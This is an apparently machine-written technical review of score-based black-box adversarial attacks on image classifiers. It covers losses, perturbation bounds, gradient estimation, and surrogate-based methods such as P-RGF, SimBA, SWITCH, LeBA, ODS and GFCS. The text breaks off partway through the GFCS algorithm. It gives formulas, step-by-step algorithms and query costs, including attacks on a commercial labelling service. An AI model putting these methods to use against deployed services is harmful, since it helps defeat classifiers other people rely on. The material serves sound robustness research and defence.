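# Black-box attacks that search over surrogate models and ensemble weights

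## Attacking a classifier from its scores alone

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For an image classifier, the change, or perturbation, is usually a faint pattern spread over the pixels. For example, the classifier may rank "dog" first for an image that a person still sees as a cat. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the usual way of finding such images to 2013, when two groups independently discovered that they could follow a gradient. The attacker computes how the model's output responds to each pixel, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that pushes the model toward an error.

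That recipe requires full, or white-box, access to the model, including its architecture and weights. Companies that run classifiers as online services seldom release these. Their customers can only submit an image and receive a reply, and an attacker limited to the same has black-box access. Each submitted image is a query. Some services return only a label. Others return a score for every class, or for the top few, and an attack that uses these scores is called score-based.

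Scores help because they change before the label does. If a small change to the image leaves the label at "cat", an attacker who gets only labels has learned almost nothing. One who gets scores may find that "cat" fell from 0.90 to 0.85, and can keep the change and build on it. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, give a rough idea of the difference on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They list averages of 30,000 to 123,407 queries for three label-only attacks and 1,665 for SimBA, their own score-based attack, which tries random directions from a fixed set and keeps those that help. (They took some of the label-only figures from other papers, so the comparison is loose.)

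### What the attacker holds

The attacker can also use surrogate models, which are models for the same task that the attacker holds in full. The attacker can reach the victim model, the one under attack, only through queries. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, calls attacks that combine surrogates with queries "hybrid". *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) presents GFCS, which tries surrogate gradients one at a time. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) presents BASES, which searches over the weights given to the surrogates in an ensemble.

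Lord and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether this attacker is realistic, and that they are interested in what the attacks reveal about the similarity of networks. Surrogates are easy to find for ImageNet. The torchvision software library offered 56 pretrained ImageNet classifiers when Cai and colleagues wrote, though they concede that other tasks may have fewer. Access to full score vectors is a stronger assumption than it may look, since Google's commercial image-labelling service, for example, usually returns only about ten labels. The victim and surrogates in the ImageNet experiments were also all trained on the same training set, which favours the attacker because, according to Suya and colleagues, transfer depends on how similar the models are.

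### Goals and losses

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, and on ImageNet there are 999 of these for each image. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier predicts the particular wrong class the attacker chose.

A label either flips or it doesn't, so the label alone gives the attacker no slope to climb. The attacker therefore computes a loss from the scores, a continuous number that rises as the attack gets closer to success. The commonest choice is the margin loss, a difference between two class scores:

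$$L(x) = f_t(x) - f_s(x)$$

In an untargeted attack, $s$ is the original class and $t$ is its strongest rival. In a targeted attack, $t$ is the target class and $s$ is the highest-scoring other class. In both cases, the value is positive if the attack has worked and negative if it has not yet worked. Some papers flip the sign and minimise the loss. Cai and colleagues do this and also set a lower bound on the loss, so that pushing the target class ahead by more than a set margin does not improve it.

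Lord and colleagues switch to a different loss for targeted attacks, $\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the target class $t$. A classifier's last layer produces a vector $z$ of raw scores, or logits, which the softmax function converts into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and its logits for a photograph of a cat are 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The table shows how two changes, each applied separately to the original image, affect the losses.

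| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck | Untargeted margin | Margin for target "truck" | Log-probability of "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −3.35 |
| Dog score falls | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −3.17 |
| Cat falls, the others rise | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 | +0.2 | −1.5 | −2.21 |

In the last row, the untargeted attack has succeeded because dog now leads cat by 0.2, while the attack targeting "truck" is still some way from succeeding. The middle row shows how the two targeted losses differ. Lowering the dog score leaves the truck margin at −3, because cat is still in front, but it raises the log-probability, which depends on every class. Lord and colleagues choose the log-probability because they want to raise the target at the expense of all other classes, rather than one in particular. Unlike the margin, the log-probability doesn't show success by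 its sign, since it is never positive, so the attacker has to check the ranking separately.

Whether the victim returns logits or probabilities makes little difference, as long as it returns them with good precision. The logarithm of 0.259/0.705 is −1, which is the logit margin again. Other papers subtract the probabilities instead. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's loss as the gap between the two largest probabilities, which the attacker tries to reduce within a fixed number of queries, so the basic setting has hardly changed since 2017.

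An attacker who uses surrogates has to decide which model's ranking determines the two classes. GFCS uses the victim's ranking. If the victim ranks cat first and dog second, the attacker computes the gradient of "dog minus cat" on the surrogate, even if the surrogate ranks truck above dog.

### How far the image may move

Attacks limit how much the image can change, because otherwise the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Some attackers look for the smallest perturbation that works. Black-box researchers more often fix a bound on the perturbation beforehand and count the queries needed to succeed within it.

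The two common measures of a perturbation's size are the l2 norm and the l-infinity norm. The l2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Both are computed over all $D$ numbers that make up the image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $D$ is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528.

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses an l2 bound of $\sqrt{0.001\,D}$ for pixel values between 0 and 1, which Lord and colleagues and Cai and colleagues also adopted. With $D$ = 150,528, the bound is about 12.3, or about 3,128 for pixel values between 0 and 255. Cai and colleagues describe $D$ as the number of pixels, but their figure of 3,128 requires counting each pixel's three colour values separately. For CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels,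 $D$ is 3,072 and the bound is about 1.75 on the 0 to 1 scale.

The formula holds the average change constant across image sizes. An attacker who spreads the largest allowed perturbation evenly can change each value by $\sqrt{0.001}$, or 0.032, which is about 8 steps out of 255. The l2 norm doesn't require an even spread, so the attacker could instead turn 150 values from fully dark to fully bright and leave the rest unchanged. The usual l-infinity bound, 16 steps out of 255, rules that out but lets every value change by 16 steps at once. A perturbation that does so has an l2 length of about 6,200, twice the l2 bound. Success rates under one norm are therefore of little use for predicting success rates under the other.

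An attack that moves in steps will eventually leave its bound, and projection returns it to the nearest allowed point. Projection clips each value separately under an l-infinity bound and shrinks the whole perturbation until its length fits under an l2 bound. For example, the perturbation (3, 4) has length 5. With a bound of 2.5, the l2 projection halves it to (1.5, 2) and keeps its direction, while the l-infinity projection clips it to (2.5, 2.5), which changes its direction slightly.

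### What a gradient costs

The attacker wants the victim's loss gradient, the direction in image space in which the loss rises fastest, and can measure it from scores alone, one coordinate at a time. The attacker queries the victim with one pixel value raised by a small amount $\sigma$, queries again with that value lowered by $\sigma$ from the original, and divides the difference between the two losses by $2\sigma$ to get the slope along that coordinate. These finite differences take two queries per coordinate, or $2D$ for the whole gradient, which is 301,056 for a 224 by 224 image. (Measuring each slope from the unchanged image instead reduces this to $D + 1$, still more than 150,000.) *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an early score-based attack, gives the figure as 536,406 evaluations for the classifier Inception-v3, whose input is 299 by 299 pixels. At 1.50 US dollars per thousand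 images, the rate that Guo and colleagues give for Google's service in 2019, the 301,056 queries would cost about 450 dollars. That covers one gradient at one point, and an attack needs a new gradient after every step.

An attacker can compute the same slopes on a surrogate without querying the target. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can compute all 150,528 slopes in a single backward pass on the attacker's own machine. The attacker then adjusts the image while holding the weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training.

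### Projected gradient steps and transfer

The standard way to use such a gradient is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack for models with full access. One step is

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\left(x_i + \eta\, g_i\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. For an l2 bound, $g_i$ is the loss gradient divided by its own length. For an l-infinity bound it is the sign of each component, so that every value moves by the full $\eta$; if the loss is close to linear, no other move inside the box raises it faster. The attacker recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats. Cheng and colleagues use an l2 step of 2, and at that size seven steps in a straight line already overshoot a bound of 12.3, after which projection does a good part of the work.

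PGD run on a surrogate produces an image that fools the surrogate and, quite often, the victim too. This tendency is called transfer. An attacker who relies on it entirely needs one query, or none. Lord and colleagues attribute transfer to networks learning similar features when they train on similar problems, and NIST cites work that finds overlaps between the decision boundaries of different models. Transfer is much weaker for targeted attacks. For MIM, an earlier transfer attack, Cai and colleagues cite success rates of up to 87.9% on some models when any wrong class will do, but about 20% at best when the attacker needs a specific class.

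A surrogate gradient can be useful even when it matches the victim's poorly. For a small step of length $\eta$, the victim's loss changes by roughly $\eta$ times the length of the victim's gradient times the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the step. A random direction in $D$ dimensions has a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is 0.0026 for a 224 by 224 color image. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 0.1, at 84 degrees to the true one, would change the loss about 39 times as much per step. The attacker can't compute this angle, but can check whether the victim's loss went up with one query after the step. Cheng and colleagues attribute the unsatisfactory success rates of pure transfer attacks to the lack of this check.

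Defenders can make all of this harder with adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which seeks the perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$ that maximizes the model's training loss $L$ at the current weights $\theta$. PGD approximates this maximum, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting examples. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest full-access attacks they tried and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. NIST counts the method among the few defences that have held up, though training takes a lot of computation and accuracy on clean images is usually lower. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023)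 observe in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same training strategy, so examples made on an ordinary surrogate transfer less well to an adversarially trained victim.

### Counting queries

The success rate is the share of images on which the attack succeeds within both its perturbation bound and its query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed per image. Careful experimenters start only from images that the victim classifies correctly, because an image it already misclassifies would count as a success without any attack. Budgets vary widely. Cheng and colleagues and Lord and colleagues allow 10,000 queries per image, while Cai and colleagues allow 500 for rival methods and 50 for their own.

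To compare costs one also needs a typical query count, and here the choice of average matters, because most images fall quickly and a few hold out for a very long time. Guo and colleagues report a median of 944 queries for SimBA against a mean of 1,665, and a median of 582 against a mean of 1,283 for a variant that searches only smooth, low-frequency patterns. With a tail like that, two averages can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. Here are invented query counts for two attacks on ten images:

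| | Queries on each image | Median | Mean | Successes within 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 464, 1,500 | 5 | 200 | 8 of 10 |
| Attack B | 30, 35, 40, 40, 45, 55, 60, 60, 65, 70 | 50 | 50 | 10 of 10 |

A's median query count is a tenth of B's, but its mean is four times B's. A is therefore better for an attacker who wants to succeed on most images with few queries, while B is better for one who must succeed on every image. If we stop both attacks at 100 queries and average over the successes only, as Cheng and colleagues do with their larger budget, A's mean drops from 200 to 4.5, because the two images that need the most queries now count as failures and are excluded. A mean query count is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate. Guo and colleagues add that a looser perturbation bound also lowers the count.

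Lord and colleagues consider means inappropriate for such distributions and report medians together with cumulative curves, which plot the share of images successfully attacked against the number of queries used. In the example, A's curve is at 80% after 8 queries and stays there until query 464, whereas B's is at zero until query 30, overtakes A's at query 65 and reaches 100% at query 70. The curves show information that the mean and median both omit, and a reader can look up the success rate for any smaller query budget.

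None of these measures includes the attacker's computing time. Suya and colleagues think evaluations should include it, since a real attacker cares about succeeding within a given time. Attacks that use surrogates can take considerable computing time. Cai and colleagues needed about 18 seconds on one graphics card to prepare a single query with 20 surrogates.

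## 2017 to 2020: from numerical gradient estimates to direct use of surrogate gradients

The earliest black-box attackers often took a single step along a surrogate's gradient and hoped that the result would transfer to the victim. According to Lord and colleagues, this worked often enough to show that networks share weaknesses, but researchers widely agreed that it was unreliable. They therefore developed the first score-based attacks, which estimated the victim's gradient from its scores without using a surrogate.

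In 2017, Chen and colleagues compared transfer attacks with ZOO, their numerical method, on a CIFAR-10 victim. For the transfer attacks, they trained a substitute model to imitate the victim, made perturbations on the substitute and submitted them to the victim. At best, 76.1% of the untargeted transfer attacks and 11.5% of the targeted ones worked, while ZOO reached 100% and about 97%. The comparison put transfer at a disadvantage because they built the substitute from 150 held-out images plus synthetic variations that the victim labelled, which made it a much weaker surrogate than a model trained on the victim's whole training set.

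Stronger surrogate-based attacks transferred better but still often failed on other models. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports that an ordinary iterative attack fooled its ImageNet surrogate 99.1% of the time, Inception-v3 20.8% of the time and an adversarially trained model 4.6% of the time. Randomly varying the input during the attack raised the success rates on the latter two models to 53.8% and 11.1%.

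These figures measure whole attacks made without any checks on the victim, so they are weak evidence about a single step. If nine steps in ten raise the victim's loss and the tenth ruins the attack, the attack counts as a failure, but an attacker who checked each step could have undone the bad one. Lord and colleagues argue that researchers, including those who used surrogate gradients, generally overestimated how often these gradients fail. In 2019, attackers usually compromised by using a surrogate gradient to bias a numerical estimate of the victim's gradient, then following that estimate.

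### Cheaper estimates, and P-RGF

Chen and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 without estimating its full gradient. In each round, they picked 128 coordinates at random, estimated the slope along each and updated those coordinates. They searched over a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to the size of the image, which cut the number of coordinates from 268,203 to 3,072. Their limit of 1,500 rounds still allowed about 384,000 queries per image, and 88.9% of the untargeted attacks succeeded. In a targeted attack chosen for its difficulty, they tried to make the model classify a bagel as a grand piano, and first succeeded in round 15,227, after roughly 3.9 million queries.

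The random gradient-free method, or RGF, uses random directions in place of coordinates. The attacker draws $q$ random vectors $u_i$ of length 1, measures the slope of the victim's loss along each, and averages the vectors with the slopes as weights:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x)}{\sigma}\, u_i$$

Each direction is added to the average if the loss rises along it and subtracted if the loss falls, so the average leans slightly toward the true gradient. Cheng and colleagues' error formula gives a typical cosine of $\sqrt{q/(D+q-1)}$ between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 0.018 for 50 directions and a 224 by 224 image. That is about seven times the typical cosine for a random direction, but each estimate takes 51 queries and the attacker needs a new one after every step.

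Cheng and colleagues' own method, P-RGF (prior-guided RGF), draws the random vectors so that they lean toward a surrogate's gradient. Let $v$ be the surrogate's loss gradient, scaled to length 1. Each vector is

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\; v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\;\, \overline{(I - vv^\top)\,\xi_i}$$

where $\xi_i$ is a random unit vector, the matrix $I - vv^\top$ removes the part of it that lies along $v$, and the bar means scaling back to length 1. The bias coefficient $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the samples lean. At $\lambda = 1$ every sample is the surrogate gradient itself, at $\lambda = 1/D$ the method reduces to plain RGF, and at $\lambda = 0$ the attacker searches only directions perpendicular to $v$.

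The best value depends on $\alpha$, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. Cheng and colleagues take $\alpha$ to be non-negative, since the attacker can reverse $v$ otherwise, and derive

$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{D+2q-2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\left(\alpha^2(D+2q-2)-1\right)}{2\alpha^2 Dq - \alpha^4 D(D+2q-2) - 1} & \text{in between} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{D+2q-2} \end{cases}$$

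The attacker also has to estimate the cosine $\alpha$. One extra query gives the slope of the victim's loss along $v$, and dividing that slope by the length of the victim's gradient gives $\alpha$. To estimate the length, the attacker measures slopes $s_j$ along $S$ random directions and computes $\sqrt{(D/S)\sum_j s_j^2}$. Cheng and colleagues set $S$ to 10 and repeat this measurement only every ten steps, since the length changes slowly. In a full step of P-RGF, the attacker estimates $\alpha$, computes $\lambda^*$, draws 50 biased vectors, queries the victim with each, averages the results, and takes a PGD step along the average.

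For $q = 50$ and a 224 by 224 image, the formula gives a $\lambda^*$ of about 0.011 when the cosine is 0.01, about 0.025 when it is 0.02, and about 0.17 when it is 0.025. From a cosine of 0.026 upward, $\lambda^*$ is 1. At 0.026 the surrogate's gradient is still 88.5 degrees away from the victim's, but in theory the attacker should follow it without making an estimate, because 50 queries would not give a better direction. P-RGF does so whenever $\lambda^*$ is 1, which saves the 50 queries.

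How often this happens depends on the stage of the attack. On Inception-v3, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Cheng and colleagues found that the surrogate gradient was useful at first but became less so with each step, while the estimate stayed better aligned with the true gradient. This is decent evidence for keeping an estimator available. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, P-RGF lowered the average number of queries from 1,309 to 745 on Inception-v3 and from 673 to 265 on ResNet-50, with equal or slightly higher success rates. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.05, the averages were 1,021 and 511, so roughly half or more of the gain came from adapting $\lambda$ during the attack, which also allows the attacker to skip estimates.

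Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) made greater use of surrogates in *Subspace Attack*. They first found that an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier failed about as often when its search was confined to 2,000 random directions as when it covered all 3,072 dimensions. They then used the gradients of up to nine surrogates as the search directions, and the attack failed much less often than with the same number of random directions. Adding random vectors to the surrogate gradients did not help.

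Their final algorithm draws one surrogate at random per step and computes its loss gradient, with some of the network's units or layers switched off to vary the direction. The attacker queries the victim twice to decide whether to shift a running gradient estimate toward or away from this direction, then steps along the estimate. Against Inception-v3, under an l-infinity bound of 0.05, the attack took 462 queries on average and failed on 1.1% of images. Bandits-TD, a surrogate-free attack that also keeps a running estimate, took 887 queries and failed on 4.2%. By mid-2019, surrogates could supply every search direction. Yan and colleagues still used these directions to update an estimate instead of stepping along them directly, and they considered attacks that rely on transfer alone too prone to failure.

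### SimBA: keep the step if it helps

Guo and colleagues had meanwhile shown that an attacker can do without a gradient estimate altogether. Their SimBA starts from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions, each of length 1, and a step size $\eta$. An untargeted attack runs as follows:

1. Draw a direction $q$ at random and remove it from the set.
2. Add $\eta q$ to the current image and query the victim. If the probability of the original class falls, keep the change.
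3. If it doesn't fall, subtract $\eta q$ from the current image instead and query again. If the probability falls now, keep this change.
4. If neither sign helps, leave the image alone. Go back to the first step until the label changes or the queries run out.

In the simplest version, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel. In the SimBA-DCT variant, each direction is a wave pattern from the discrete cosine transform, and the attacker starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies.

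The minus step works because the victim's probability changes almost linearly over small distances, so if a step in one direction raises it, the opposite step usually lowers it. On a ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues found that one of the two signs lowered the probability for 98% of low-frequency directions and 73% of pixel directions. A round takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, close to the 1.5 expected if the first sign were right half the time.

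Steps in perpendicular directions never cancel each other, and they make the size of the perturbation predictable. By the Pythagorean theorem, $T$ accepted steps of size $\eta$ give an l2 length of exactly $\eta\sqrt{T}$. With Guo and colleagues' step size of 0.2, the attacker could accept about 3,760 steps before reaching the l2 bound of 12.3 that others use for 224 by 224 images.

Any single direction in this search is a poor match for the victim's gradient. This matters little, according to Guo and colleagues, because natural images lie close to a decision boundary, so an attack can cross it without following the gradient closely. On ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,665 queries. Bandits-TD, which puts much more work into each direction, succeeded on 80.5% with an average of 5,251. Guo and colleagues also tested SimBA on Google's labelling service, trying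 to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images. It succeeded on about 70% of them within 5,000 calls per image, or $7.50 at the listed price, compared with 25% for a label-only attack.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Square Attack* that SimBA adds only small changes and can never undo a poor one, because all later directions are perpendicular to it. Their own attack is also a random search without surrogates, but it uses nearly the whole perturbation bound from the start. In the l-infinity version, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe up or down by the full bound. In each round, the attacker then picks a square at a random position, shifts each of its colour channels fully up or fully down, and keeps the result if one query shows an improvement. The squares shrink on a fixed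 schedule. In the l2 version, the attacker has to remove perturbation from one part of the image before adding some elsewhere, because the bound applies to all pixels together.

Square Attack proved a strong baseline even for attackers who have surrogates. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compared it with P-RGF on the same ImageNet images, under the same l2 bound, against five victim models. Square Attack had the higher success rate on all five and needed fewer queries on four, for example 352 against 751 on Inception-v3. P-RGF needed fewer queries only on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as its surrogate, ResNet-152. P-RGF may have done worse because surrogates help little, or because its gradient estimator made poor use of the surrogate. The attacks of 2020 point to the second explanation.

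### SWITCH: the surrogate gradient or its opposite

Ma, Cheng and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on P-RGF, combined a SimBA-like test with the surrogate's loss gradient in *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020). Their attack, SWITCH, computes the surrogate's normalised loss gradient $\hat g$ at the current image, steps along it and queries the victim. If the victim's loss has not fallen, SWITCH keeps the step. Otherwise it goes back and steps along $-\hat g$ instead, which takes a second query.

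The justification is the same near-linearity that SimBA relies on. But the victim's loss is not exactly linear, so both steps can lower it. Plain SWITCH then takes the step that lowers it less. The variant SWITCH_RGF instead uses a batch of queries, such as 50, to compute an RGF estimate and steps in that direction.

The table gives results on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with DenseNet-121 as the victim, ResNet-101 as the surrogate and an l2 bound of 2. The averages include only successful attacks.

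| Attack | Untargeted: success | Untargeted: average queries | Targeted: success | Targeted: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradient, never reversed | 25.6% | 399 | 4.3% | 889 |
| SWITCH | 98.6% | 174 | 74.7% | 1,241 |
| SWITCH_RGF | 99.4% | 1,010 | 83.0% | 3,486 |
| P-RGF | 99.5% | 1,218 | 84.1% | 3,714 |
| Square Attack | 98.5% | 566 | 70.1% | 2,595 |

The first two rows use the same surrogate and the same gradients. An attacker who always follows them succeeds on a quarter of the images, while one who can reverse a bad step succeeds on nearly all of them. This shows that the low success rates of pure transfer understate how useful surrogate gradients are. P-RGF also had this surrogate, and used seven times as many queries to gain one more percentage point. Its advantage was larger in targeted attacks, where it succeeded on 84% of images against 75% for SWITCH.

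SWITCH did less well under the l-infinity norm. Against one CIFAR-10 victim, a 272-layer PyramidNet, it succeeded on 77.2% of images, while Square Attack succeeded on all of them with fewer queries. Nor was the surrogate right most of the time. In the untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its gradient lowered the victim's loss in 50% to 62% of all steps, and reversing it then raised the loss above its previous value in 60% to 92% of those cases. (These shares count steps and not images, so the long attacks on stubborn images weigh most.)

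Ma and colleagues also measured how well surrogate gradients match the victim's. For eight surrogates and a CIFAR-10 victim, the average cosine in untargeted attacks ranged from 0.11 to 0.24 (angles of 84 to 76 degrees). With these surrogates, SWITCH succeeded on 96% to 99% of images, with averages of 48 to 147 queries. With a random vector in place of the surrogate gradient, it succeeded on 82%, with an average of 751 queries. A closer match didn't always mean fewer queries, since the surrogate that needed the fewest had a cosine of 0.18.

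### SimBA++ and LeBA: transfer between searches

Yang and colleagues kept SimBA's search and changed it in stages, which shows what each addition contributed. In the first stage, SimBA+, the attacker draws pixel coordinates with probability proportional to the absolute size of the surrogate's gradient there, instead of uniformly, and so more often picks pixels to which the surrogate is sensitive. The attacker then blurs the single changed coordinate into a small smooth spot, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar effects. The attacker uses the surrogate only to choose where to change the image, and still queries the victim to determine the sign of each change.

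SimBA++ runs the SimBA+ search but interrupts it at regular intervals to try a transfer attack. Each time, the attacker runs ten steps of TIMI, an existing transfer attack that smooths the surrogate's gradient and carries momentum from step to step. The attacker then queries the victim and keeps the result only if it improves the loss. Yang and colleagues argue that transfer gives the search a warm start and that alternating between the two helps each get past points where it would get stuck alone.

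Their last stage, LeBA (Learnable Black-Box Attack), also trains the surrogate during the attack. Every pair of queries reveals something about the victim's gradient. If two images differ by a small perturbation $\Delta$, and the victim's probabilities for the original class are $P$ and $P'$, then the change in log-probability is approximately the victim's gradient multiplied by $\Delta$. LeBA adjusts the surrogate's weights so that its own gradient $g_s$ predicts the same change, by minimising

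$$\left(g_s^\top \Delta - \gamma\,(\log P' - \log P)\right)^2$$

where $\gamma$ corrects for the different scales of the two gradients. A second term pulls the surrogate's probabilities toward the victim's. The attacker has to differentiate through a gradient to do this, which costs computing time but no queries.

On Inception-v3, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the stages compare as follows:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
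|---|---|---|
| TIMI alone (pure transfer) | 49.0% | – |
| SimBA with smoothing | 97.8% | 875 |
| SimBA+ | 98.2% | 725 |
| SimBA++ | 99.2% | 296 |
| LeBA | 99.4% | 244 |

Most of the saving came from the transfer attempts, which lowered the average from 725 queries to 296, although this ordinary transfer attack fails on half of the images when used alone. Choosing pixels by the surrogate's gradient had already saved 150 queries, and training the surrogate saved another 52. Training also helped on new images, a result the table leaves out. Yang and colleagues reused the surrogate they had trained on these 1,000 images, without further training, on 1,000 new ones, and it lowered the average from 183 queries to 151.

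### ODS: random combinations of class scores

SWITCH and SimBA++ both use gradients of an attack loss. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, had found earlier that year that a surrogate helps even when its gradients have nothing to do with the attacker's goal. Their starting point was that random noise in an image barely moves a classifier's scores. To get directions that do move them, they choose a random change in the scores first and then ask the surrogate how to bring it about. For a surrogate $g$ with $C$ class scores, the direction is

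$$d_{\text{ODS}}(x, g, w) = \frac{\nabla_x\left(w^\top g(x)\right)}{\left\lVert \nabla_x\left(w^\top g(x)\right)\right\rVert_2}$$

where each of the $C$ weights in $w$ is a random number between −1 and 1. The name stands for output diversified sampling. In a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks, one draw might give the weights 0.3, −0.8 and 0.5. The direction then raises cat and truck scores and lowers the dog score on the surrogate, whatever the attacker wants the victim to see.

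To check that such directions also move another network's scores, Tashiro and colleagues computed them on a VGG-19 and applied them to a ResNet-50. The outputs of the perturbed images were 0.79 apart on average, compared with 0.07 for random noise.

ODS can replace the random directions in other attacks. SimBA-ODS is SimBA with a new ODS direction in each round, drawn from a randomly chosen surrogate at the current image. The directions are no longer perpendicular, so the $\eta\sqrt{T}$ formula no longer holds. Against ResNet-50, with four surrogates, the average number of queries fell from 909 to 242 in untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 in targeted ones, and the median perturbation was about half as large.

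ODS-RGF replaces the $u_i$ in the RGF formula with ODS directions. With one surrogate under the l2 norm, it averaged 133 queries in untargeted attacks, compared with 211 for P-RGF, and 1,043 in targeted attacks, compared with 2,296. The victim and surrogate were both ResNets, but Tashiro and colleagues report similar results with a VGG-19 surrogate. Lord and colleagues later found that most of ODS-RGF's advantage over P-RGF in their own tests came from different default settings. Surrogates helped less under the l-infinity norm, where ODS-RGF averaged 78 queries in untargeted attacks with four surrogates, while Square Attack averaged 60 without any.

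### Why so few directions matter

Lord and colleagues explain the success of ODS with an argument from linear algebra. Close to an image, a classifier behaves almost like a linear function:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ has one row per class, which is the gradient of that class's score. If a perturbation $\delta$ is perpendicular to every row, then $J\delta$ is zero and no score changes in the linearised model. Only the part of $\delta$ in the span of the rows, which Lord and colleagues call the coimage, affects the linearised scores.

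Inception-v3 takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 input values and returns 1,000 scores, so its Jacobian has 1,000 rows, which span at most 1,000 dimensions. The other dimensions, at least 267,203 of them, have no effect on the linearised model's scores, and a random direction lies almost entirely in them. An ODS direction is a weighted sum of the rows of the surrogate's Jacobian, so it has no component in the dimensions that don't affect the linearised surrogate.

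The gradient of any loss computed from the scores lies in the victim's coimage. A direction drawn uniformly from the full space has a typical cosine of 0.0019 with that gradient, while one drawn uniformly from the coimage would have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.032. A small step along the second direction would therefore typically change the loss about 16 times as much.

The attacker, however, can compute only the surrogate's coimage, so the argument must assume that the victim also responds to the directions to which the surrogate responds. The dimension count does not support this assumption, since two 1,000-dimensional subspaces placed at random in a space of 268,203 dimensions would barely overlap. A direction from one would keep only about 6% of its length when projected onto the other. The overlap has to come from the networks having learned similar features.

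Tashiro and colleagues tested this by using networks with random weights as surrogates. These networks have coimages as small as those of trained networks, but their ODS directions did not produce diverse outputs on the victim. Consistent with this, Yan and colleagues found that the span of their surrogates' gradients contained more of the victim's true gradient than the span of equally many random directions did.

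Surrogates can help attack images from classes they were not trained on. In another experiment, Tashiro and colleagues trained surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that did not include those of the attacked images, and used them to supply directions for a label-only attack. After 1,000 queries, the median perturbation was 11.3 in l2 norm, compared with 45.1 for random directions and 7.6 for surrogates trained on the full dataset. Most of the surrogates' benefit thus came from a general sensitivity to image features, which carried over to classes absent from their training data.

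ODS still uses the surrogate inefficiently because it spreads random weights over all 1,000 class scores, while an untargeted attack only needs to raise one score relative to another. The gradient of the margin loss is also a weighted sum of the class-score gradients, but its weights are 1 for the rival class, −1 for the original class and 0 for the other 998.

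## 2022: trying surrogate gradients one at a time

At ICLR 2022, a machine-learning conference, Lord and colleagues presented an attack called GFCS, for "Gradient First, Coimage Second". The attacker steps along one surrogate's loss gradient, keeps the step if the victim's loss rises, and otherwise tries the next surrogate. If none of the surrogates' gradients helps, the attacker falls back on ODS directions, which are random combinations of a surrogate's class-score gradients and so lie in its coimage. Like SimBA, GFCS tests both signs of a direction, but it doesn't use SimBA's pixel or wave directions. The attacker never estimates the victim's gradient.

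### The algorithm

The attacker needs a pool of one or more surrogates, a loss, a step length $\eta$ and an l2 bound. One query with the original image gives the victim's starting loss and its ranking of the classes. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. If the pool still holds surrogates, draw one at random and remove it. Compute its loss gradient at the current image and scale it to length 1. This is the direction $q$.
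2. If the pool is empty, pick any surrogate at random and draw an ODS direction from it as $q$.
3. Add $\eta q$ to the current image, project the result back inside the bound and query the victim. If the victim's loss is higher than before, keep the new image.
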